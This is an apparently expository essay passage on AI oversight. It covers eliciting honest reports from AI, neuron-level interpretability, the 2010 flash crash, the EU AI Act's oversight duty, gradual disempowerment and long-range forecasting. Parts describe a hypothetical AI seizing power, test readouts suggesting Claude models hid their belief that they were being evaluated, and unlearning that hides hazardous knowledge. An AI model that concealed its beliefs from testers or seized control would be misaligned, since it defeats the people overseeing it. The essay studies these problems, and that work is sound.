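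The builder does better by comparing answers across scenes. Two thefts might be nearly identical except that the photograph over the lens is crooked in the first and perfectly straight in the second. A reporter that mentions only the first theft is probably describing what people would notice. To beat this check, the breaker needs a reporter that keeps its false stories consistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument for such a reporter is far from conclusive.

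A method that loses this game could still work in practice, because the breaker needs only one possible network where the method fails, and real training might never produce that network. But the builder has no guarantee that the method will work. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that any method could provide such a guarantee at perhaps 50%.

### Leaving the verdict to later people

An honest reporter would tell people the facts, but a future run by advanced AI might be so strange that people today could not tell whether those facts were good news. Christiano and colleagues suggest that judges instead score a possible future by whether the people in it are safe and still have their options open, and leave those people to decide what the world should be like.

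Their example is Cakey, an AI that developers train to bake delicious cakes. Once it becomes very intelligent, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks for ever. To avoid this, developers would try to turn the skills and knowledge that such training produces into instructions that people with AI assistants could use. The reporter would translate the picture of the world behind those instructions into terms such as "people" and "alive". The assisted people would then score predicted futures, and developers would use the scores to train a different AI to act.

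This replaces a question that is hard to evaluate with one that is easier to verify. A medieval farmer could not have judged whether an airport was a good idea, but would have understood a report that the people there were alive, unhurt and free to close it.

The plan assumes that the reporter is honest about ordinary facts even when nobody can check them, a problem the repairs did not solve. It also assumes that the facts stay ordinary. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside, but the future may contain many of them. For example, people may disagree about whether someone is alive if a computer is running an emulation of that person's brain. Finally, the plan assumes that the new AI will behave after its release as it did in training. Christiano and colleagues accept that it might not, and that the results could be catastrophic, though they expect methods for training an honest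 reporter to help here too.

The plan's assumptions about people are harder to test. Later people have to reach better conclusions than today's judges would, and nobody can confirm in advance that they will. They might be safe and comfortable but have adopted their AI's opinions on everything. A judge would have to distinguish this from real deliberation, which is much harder than locating a diamond. The plan also relies on whoever is alive later, not on the idealised wiser selves of extrapolated volition, so their mistakes would count. Keeping options open also means postponing irreversible decisions, some of which may be too urgent to postpone.

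### Machine concepts and human concepts

A reporter can answer a question without teaching anyone the predictor's concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter can search those points for the diamond and answer in one word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, which requires understanding the concepts the network uses.

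Humans already have some of a machine's concepts, and AlphaZero's network had counterparts of many familiar chess concepts. Other machine concepts are new to people, but they can learn them, as the grandmasters partly did with AlphaZero's habit of regrouping its pieces across the board. Any that people could never learn are alien concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a neural network uses to generalise to cases outside its training data. If the conjecture is true, those algorithms contain no alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. This gives researchers a reason to hope it is true, but is not evidence for it.

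Their account of explanation does offer some support. A network can handle new cases only if it has found regularities in its data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace a long table of a swinging pendulum's positions. So a network that generalises well should have an explanation much shorter than a list of all its weights.

But people might not understand the shorter description either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. The principle also does not cover answers a network has memorised. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought language models might do at least some of their thinking in "quite alien" ways that had no short explanation.

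An explanation can also match all of a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match. Suppose two pupils both answer that 15 × 15 is 225, one by multiplying and the other from memory. Long multiplication would explain both answers, but only the first pupil used it. The training scenes in the vault have the same weakness, because they test only the reporter's answers, not how it reached them.

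### Written reasoning and internal readouts

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is the easiest evidence to read because most of it is in ordinary words, but it may not accurately describe what produced the answer. For example, the chess program QUEEN's explanations sometimes include tactics that are not on the board. Christiano and colleagues raised the possibility that models might become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities. It would then be less clear whether a model's words explained its own beliefs or predicted what a human would say. A model that predicted what a human would say would write very legible reasoning, for the same reason that a human simulator's answers would sound sensible.

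Researchers have therefore tried to put a model's internal states into words directly. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of work by Anthropic, describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into readable text. In safety tests of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, these readouts suggested that the models believed they were being evaluated more often than they said so. If the readouts are right, the models' answers left out something the testers needed to know.

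Whether these readouts are right is the vault owner's question again. An autoencoder normally learns to compress its input into another form and then rebuild the input from that form. If a program can rebuild the numbers from a sentence, the sentence must contain information about them. But that information need not be in the ordinary meaning of the words, and a false readout that was fluent and plausible would be hard to distinguish from a true one.

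Readouts may also miss most of a model's internal activity. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes Anthropic researchers as writing that another of their tools, the J-lens, accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Viswanath inserted concepts into a different model, Llama-70B, through the part of its activity that the J-lens leaves out. The insertion affected the model's behavior, even though it generated text denying that anything was there.

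### What a single neuron does

A more direct approach is to examine the network's internal parts. A neuron, one of the smallest, outputs a single number. Researchers once hoped to find a neuron for each concept, but in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, they found one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons, an idea they called superposition.

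Starting in 2023, researchers trained separate programs to split these mixtures into cleaner units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how excitement about this method faded over the next two years. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a unit that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text with no logical connection to God.

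In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had popularised superposition, said that they had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A V shape is a familiar concept, but researchers had missed it because they were looking for a kind of object.

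Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also audited Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. He counted the positive and negative outputs of each neuron separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, but in a different model, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

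These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts such offshoots as natural extensions of a single job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition is too loose.

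Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could pass Shone and Dunlap's test and still serve different functions at different times.

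The stricter test is whether a description of a neuron can be used to predict what it will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish a passage that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than ruling out near misses, a test that most of the chess explanations Press and Golubev examined failed. A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its strong outputs with predictions based only on the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. The agents could also write text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments.

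This is good evidence for explanatory optimism about individual neurons. With a lot of help from AI, people can say what most of them respond to and can apply that knowledge to new text. A few neurons still seem to have unrelated functions, and researchers have not yet explained some others. Nobody has shown that any of these neurons represent alien concepts, but an observer who lacked a concept might well describe a neuron that represents it as a confused mix, or describe only the part of its function they could name.

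### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Nanda calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that neurons may do things together that nobody would guess from a correct description of each one. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs.

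Larger models also use more neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as accurately as it does with all its neurons. From the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to examine the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

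Some tasks need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in most of their model and made its predictions only slightly worse. But that is an average over a great deal of text, and it would hardly change if the weak outputs they removed included a mechanism that mattered once in a million passages.

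The connections between neurons can mislead as well. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are useless or even harmful to the model. A network's components communicate through a channel too narrow to keep them all apart, so two components that are never active together can still be strongly connected. Someone who read the network like a computer program would mistake such a connection for part of a working mechanism.

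Cammarata expects the task to get easier as researchers map more of the network, because each neuron they explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He suggests that mapping the whole network may be simpler than searching for one elusive thing such as deception, though he calls the larger hope highly speculative. The Riemann proof offers some precedent, since mathematicians have been working through it in parts, but a proof checker had already verified the whole proof. No program can check that a network contains no dangerous combination, partly because nobody has defined exactly what counts as one.

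Researchers have already used neurons to help reveal knowledge that a model does not show. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous facts, and judge the result by whether it stops answering questions about them correctly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped show how the methods hid it.

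The vault's owner could use neurons in a similar way without reading the whole network. They would look for neurons that track the diamond's position, then test whether the reporter's answers change with those neurons or with the ones that carry the forecast footage. This could expose a human simulator even in scenes where its answers were correct. The test works only if the predictor has neurons that a person would recognise as tracking a diamond. If that information is spread over thousands of neurons that each represent something else, the owner would need a translator to find it.

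## The 2010 flash crash: a machine-run market explained months later

The programs that traded American shares in 2010 had far less knowledge than the AI in the vault example, and most of them followed fairly simple rules about prices and volumes. But on the afternoon of 6 May, they took part in a crash that nobody watching could explain. The Dow Jones index of leading shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen.

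### From 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to one large sale on a day when prices were already falling. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses, so it set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

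The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the number it tried to sell rose from 1,800 to 5,400. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of it that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any time. They bought some of the fund's contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, which made the fund's program try to sell more.

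| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls about 5%. Some traders buy it cheaply and sell the matching shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more. |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading. |
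| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the fall. |

The exchange told the Senate Banking Committee that just before the pause, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's software checked for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the software found that waiting orders would move the price too far, it stopped all trades for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still place, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does every day.

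Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades. A person who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but a person who had sold it for $17 did not. The cancelled trades made up about 0.3% of the 7.1 million that the SEC, in a preliminary count, found between 2:40 and 3:00.

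### Ten years of explanations

The regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days but did not publish their explanation until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Explaining a fall that lasted minutes had taken them nearly five months, and the argument over it went on for years. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund had never placed an order that would trade immediately. Two economists who had the fund's records found that about half its orders were of that kind.

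In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market, moved them whenever the price moved, and cancelled nearly all of them before anyone could buy. Other traders saw what looked like a crowd of sellers. The CFTC said the program had run for more than two hours before the crash and contributed to it. Sarao pleaded guilty, and the CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which he admitted its allegations.

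His plea did not settle what effect his orders had. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on where the price went next. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and they agreed with the regulators about the fund's sale. But they could not rule out that another firm's program had reacted to his orders, because outside analysts cannot see how those programs worked. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

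Even the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that during the fall, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, arrived later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reporting system began to mark the reports as late. The recovery started almost at once. Buyers may have come back because of the pause, because they could trust the data again, or both.

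### No program to ask

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini account for 6 May and the three days before it. It reports that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern while prices collapsed as they had on the earlier days. Even on a normal day, these traders made 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting offer to buy, but 55% of those made just before the price dropped a step. They were also never going to absorb the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts, since they and slower firms in the same line of business together never held more than 6,000.

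An inspector who had studied each high-frequency program on Wednesday would therefore have known fairly well how it would behave on Thursday, but could still have failed to foresee the crash, which arose from how the programs responded to one another and to the sale. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because in both, the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, and problems spread quickly.

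This obstacle differs from the one in chess or the vault. AlphaZero had learned concepts that grandmasters lacked, and the predictor in the vault represented the fact that a thief had covered the lens. In the market, no program represented the crash as a whole, so even a perfectly honest reporter attached to each program could have explained little of the crash.

A more intelligent person at a trading screen would not have done much better. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the last part of the fall took half a second. An emulated brain running thousands of times faster could have kept up, but it could not have seen the rules inside other firms' programs.

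Still, anyone at the fund could have found the danger beforehand with pencil and paper, by asking what the program would do if its own sales drove up the volume. The exchange's engineers already knew that stop orders can set one another off, so they could design a pause without knowing who would start the next chain or why.

### Halts and records

The pause would have worked the same way if the cause had been a mistyped order or a fraud. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced similar pauses for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial rule that stops trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moves by 10% or more within five minutes. Nobody has to decide whether the price move is justified before trading stops.

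Audit records are also useful when no one can follow events as they happen. The exchanges used them that evening to identify the trades to cancel, and investigators used them years later to study Sarao's orders. The cancellations limited the harm to investors while the cause was still unknown, though the records did nothing to slow the fall itself.

These protections suited the market because stopping it for a few seconds did little damage and most of the worst trades could be undone. Nobody can pause software while it is landing an aircraft, or undo surgery that a hospital has performed. A halt also has to be triggered by a number that visibly changes when something goes wrong. If the bank's network rejects the wrong loan applicants, no price collapses, and the bank may never find out which of them would have repaid. Halts did not end flash crashes. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a sudden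 swing in the market for American government debt in October 2014, and suggest such events may have become normal.

### A legal duty to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act classes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk, so the article would cover the refused loan. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

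That standard is modest, because an overseer could know that the bank's network is unreliable for people who have recently moved without knowing why it refused this particular woman. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override or stop the system, so understanding is not the only safeguard. But the article sets no test of an overseer's understanding, and a company could try to meet the standard with a manual and a training course.

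In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for people who decide whether to train or release the most advanced AI. They worry about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good one used to show that its writers understood the system. Now that AI can draft one and companies are in a hurry, a company may have a persuasive safety case that nobody really understands.

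Under a proposal published in August 2026, the person responsible would sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering it over an alternative. For each, the signer should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. Suggested exercises include defending the safety case without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of AI output.

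The signer must also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works is harmless if an executive needs only its result. If the decision depends on an assumption the executive only half understands, they must learn more, show good reason to trust someone who does understand it, or hold off. Unlike a signature alone, the list gives an auditor something to question.

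Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted an AI agent to write the robots' software. The team started from Google DeepMind's published safety case, but that case covered use inside Google and addressed only very severe harm. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean losses of more than a billion dollars, whereas the fictional company wanted to keep losses below ten million dollars. After twelve weeks, the team had changed the question from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in better controls first. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

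So far this shows only that the method helps people think. Nobody has yet given the tests to a decision-maker, so it is unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what happens when a chief executive trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers.

The statement could have helped in 2010. A fund manager who had to predict how the selling program would behave when volume surged might well have noticed the problem. But the manager could not have said how hundreds of other firms' programs would respond, and this would have belonged at the top of an honest list of gaps. Adding a price limit to the program would then have been sensible, even though the gap remained.

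### Code that arrives faster than its reviewers can read

Software companies already face a slower version of the market's problem. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

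This is good news for the company, but it is weak evidence that anyone still understands the code. If three of every hundred changes had to be reversed before, two hundred changes at the same rate would mean six reversals. A company also reverses only the mistakes that somebody notices. And if a reviewer has two hours a day, going from eight changes to sixteen cuts the time for each from fifteen minutes to seven and a half.

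Reviewers can have other AI systems read some of the code, which is one aim of scalable oversight, and they can rely on protections like the market's. Automated tests can block a faulty change, and a company can release new code to a few users first and restore the old version if errors increase. These protections work well for obvious failures, such as a payment page that stops loading. But a change that weakens security without causing errors may go undetected for months, and by then hundreds of later changes may depend on it.

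Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, worries about the same pattern in institutions generally. A system that advises on financial risk or military supplies may be right so often that people come to depend on it, even though they cannot examine its reasoning. Park wants the claims behind important decisions to be written in a form that software can check, so that nobody has to trust a fluent explanation. He accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. He also describes an attempt to translate an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős into Lean. The automated translator filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and people who knew the mathematics had to identify what was missing.

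The exchange limited the fall by pausing trading, even though no one understood the crash at the time. This suggests that Park goes too far in concluding that nobody can govern a system nobody understands. But people who understood markets had designed the pause, and others needed the same knowledge to reconstruct what had happened. A country that stopped training such people could keep using its old safeguards for a while, but would struggle to design new ones.

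### When institutions stop needing people who understand

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why that might happen without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may look sensible by itself, and an organisation that refuses may lose out to a competitor.

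Human understanding could disappear in the same way. A bank pays loan officers for their judgment. Once a network predicts defaults better and more cheaply, the bank can let them go, and soon nobody there can tell when a loan has been wrongly refused. If its rivals do the same, customers who want an explanation can't get a better one elsewhere. Laws and markets that AI systems write and run for one another might also become too complicated for people to follow, because nobody in charge would gain much by keeping them simple.

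One reply is that people have never needed to understand institutions in detail to control them. Most voters couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they know whether they can afford their rent and can vote a government out. In the terms of the loan example, they can judge a result without understanding how it came about. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this works only while governments depend on voters, and that AI may also shape what voters believe and want.

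The same technology could plausibly keep people informed, provided that AI advisers report honestly on matters their users cannot check. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. A borrower with a capable and loyal adviser might understand why a loan was refused better than most loan officers ever did, and citizens with such advisers might notice that they were losing influence and organise against it. Even then, competition would remain a problem, because a company might knowingly give up something valuable if its rivals had done so.

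Laws such as Article 14 address that problem directly, since a rule that binds every bank puts none of them at a disadvantage. This is probably the best reply, as long as the requirement does not become just signing a form. Regulators would also need to keep enough expertise of their own to notice if it did.

A trading halt would not protect against a change this slow, because no single day would look alarming. A regulator could instead track a slower measure, such as the share of refused loans that a named employee can explain to the customer, and intervene if it fell below a set level. The regulator would have to choose that level and test the employees' explanations while some people could still tell a true explanation from a false one that sounded right.

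## The Year 2000 as seen from 1967: a test of long-range foresight

A regulator who decides now how many refused loans a bank must be able to explain is partly guessing what banks will be like in twenty years. Some long-range forecasts are old enough to check. The best-known are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, then co-founded the Hudson Institute, whose staff did the five years of work behind the book.

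### One hundred innovations

The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely to arrive by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 one that had not come true yet, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking.

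Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Averaging marks like these is a little dubious, because if four judges give a 1 and four give a 3, the forecast counts as accurate even though half the panel thinks it has not happened. Muehlhauser doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

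Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and those about computers and communications did much better than the rest. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The fourth was about uses for lasers. Albright attributes the success of the computer and communications forecasts to underlying technology that kept getting better and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment with it, and their work helped keep the trend going.

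That advice is easier to follow in hindsight. The economist John Kay, writing about the Hudson Institute's forecasts, points out that anyone in 1966 who had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have predicted too little. A forecaster in 1967 had to know which trends would last, and could not tell that from the trends alone.

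### One hit and one miss

Forecast 71, among the four best-rated, predicted inexpensive, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, both locally and worldwide, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". By 2000, millions of homes were on the internet, and glass fibres carried laser light under the oceans. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted the price, the reach and one of the materials. But nothing in the entry suggests that people would use the network to shop, find a partner or argue with strangers.

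Forecast 27, one of the four worst, was that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation, mining and generating power. This was less foolish in 1967 than it sounds now. In 1962, American engineers had set off a nuclear bomb under the Nevada desert to test whether such blasts could dig harbours and canals. The explosion left a crater about 100 metres deep but spread radioactive fallout, and the United States gave up the idea in the 1970s. Soviet engineers did use nuclear explosions for civilian projects, so a generous judge could have called the forecast partly right. The entry gives no threshold for how common the practice had to become.

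Two of the other worst-rated forecasts, about human hibernation, failed because nobody found a safe way to do it. Engineers did know how to dig with nuclear explosives, and that forecast was wrong mainly about what people would accept. Kay gives a milder example, automated grocery stores, which he thought were technically feasible but unwanted.

### How sure they were

Whether 45% is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. This could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance.

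A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, helps to settle this. Kahn and Wiener describe these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than that, they must have given each item more than an 83% chance. They should then have expected at least 83 successes, but they got about 45. By comparison, untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

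Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he notes that they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. It is also hard to judge how difficult their forecasts were, because nobody polled other experts at the time for comparison. For example, big companies already had computers in 1967, so plenty of people might have predicted that business use would become pervasive.

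### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few systematic studies, including Albright's, but they all had many of the same problems.

Vague wording was one of the worst problems in checking the forecasts. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people, millions or billions. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check, and it was a few percent too high. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, though. Another from 1980 said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but researchers found sources for other years and had to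 estimate the number.

Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, or wrote "likely", which readers interpret in very different ways. Few had much reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check the forecasts later.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. A random guess gets that right a third of the time, so he could measure how much better experts did. Some of his questions looked 25 years ahead. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy fell towards chance by less than he had assumed, but people often cite the results as showing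 that it falls all the way to chance after five years.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objects to treating this as a yes-or-no question. That seems right, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but nobody can reliably predict an election two terms away. Tetlock's method is also limited for very strange futures, because somebody has to write down the possible answers in advance, and nobody can do that for a development that depends on an idea people do not have yet.

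### "Maybe 2050"

Even experts can be badly wrong about timing in their own field. TheZvi quotes Terence Tao as saying, 35 days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, that it needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". A columnist in The New Indian Express reports him as taking a firmer view, that nobody could expect a solution before 2050, whereas "maybe 2050" leaves room for an earlier date. In both versions, Tao expected to wait much longer than five weeks. Both reports are second-hand and neither includes a probability, which are two of the faults that Muehlhauser found in the old forecasts.

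So did almost everyone else. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 shortly before the announcement. Claude put the chance at 0.05% for the next 40 days. One writer, Myk, got the date right, as a few people will when enough of them guess. In a story he posted in July 2026, the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the day the Lean groups certified the real proof, though the proof in the story fits in a tweet and the real one ran to 17 million lines.

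Tao was better at predicting the general direction. He had earlier said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would solve thousands of conjectures, including perhaps a few high-profile ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 he said the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof's long chains of theta lifts arguably fit that description. He misjudged how soon a machine would find them.

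*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a set of slides from October, also describes what the change would mean for mathematicians. When proofs were scarce, solving a problem usually brought understanding, so mathematicians could roughly measure progress by the number of problems solved. Tao argued that this measure no longer worked once machines made proofs abundant. A few weeks later, he said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did".

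### Predicting a machine and living with it

Tao was wrong about when a technology would produce a result but largely right about what the result would be like for the people around it. Kahn and Wiener got the timing of communication networks right but were largely wrong about what living with them would be like. These are separate abilities. The US National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting such things as a machine's invention, timing, performance or spread, and someone could predict all of these perfectly without knowing how people would live with the machine.

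Seeing an invention does not always help people predict its future. Western Union, a telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* lists this among the examples given by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who found that people who were there when the telephone, the laser and the computer were invented often misjudged what would come of them.

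People are much better at understanding a way of life once they are living it than at foreseeing it. Someone who was 20 when Kahn and Wiener's book came out was 53 in 2000. Few 20-year-olds in 1967 had imagined email, but by 2000 many of them used it at work and could explain how it had changed their jobs. They didn't need to have foreseen it, because they had thirty-three years to get used to computers gradually.

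### A visitor from 1500

Even across five centuries, learning about a discovery is far easier than predicting it. A cloth merchant in Florence in 1500 could not have predicted penicillin. To describe it in any detail, she would have needed the idea that living things too small to see cause disease, and with that idea she would have been well on the way to discovering it herself. But if she fell asleep then and woke up today, a teacher could show her a drop of pond water under a microscope, then a dish in which bacteria have died around a spot of mould, and she could understand the main idea by the end of the afternoon.

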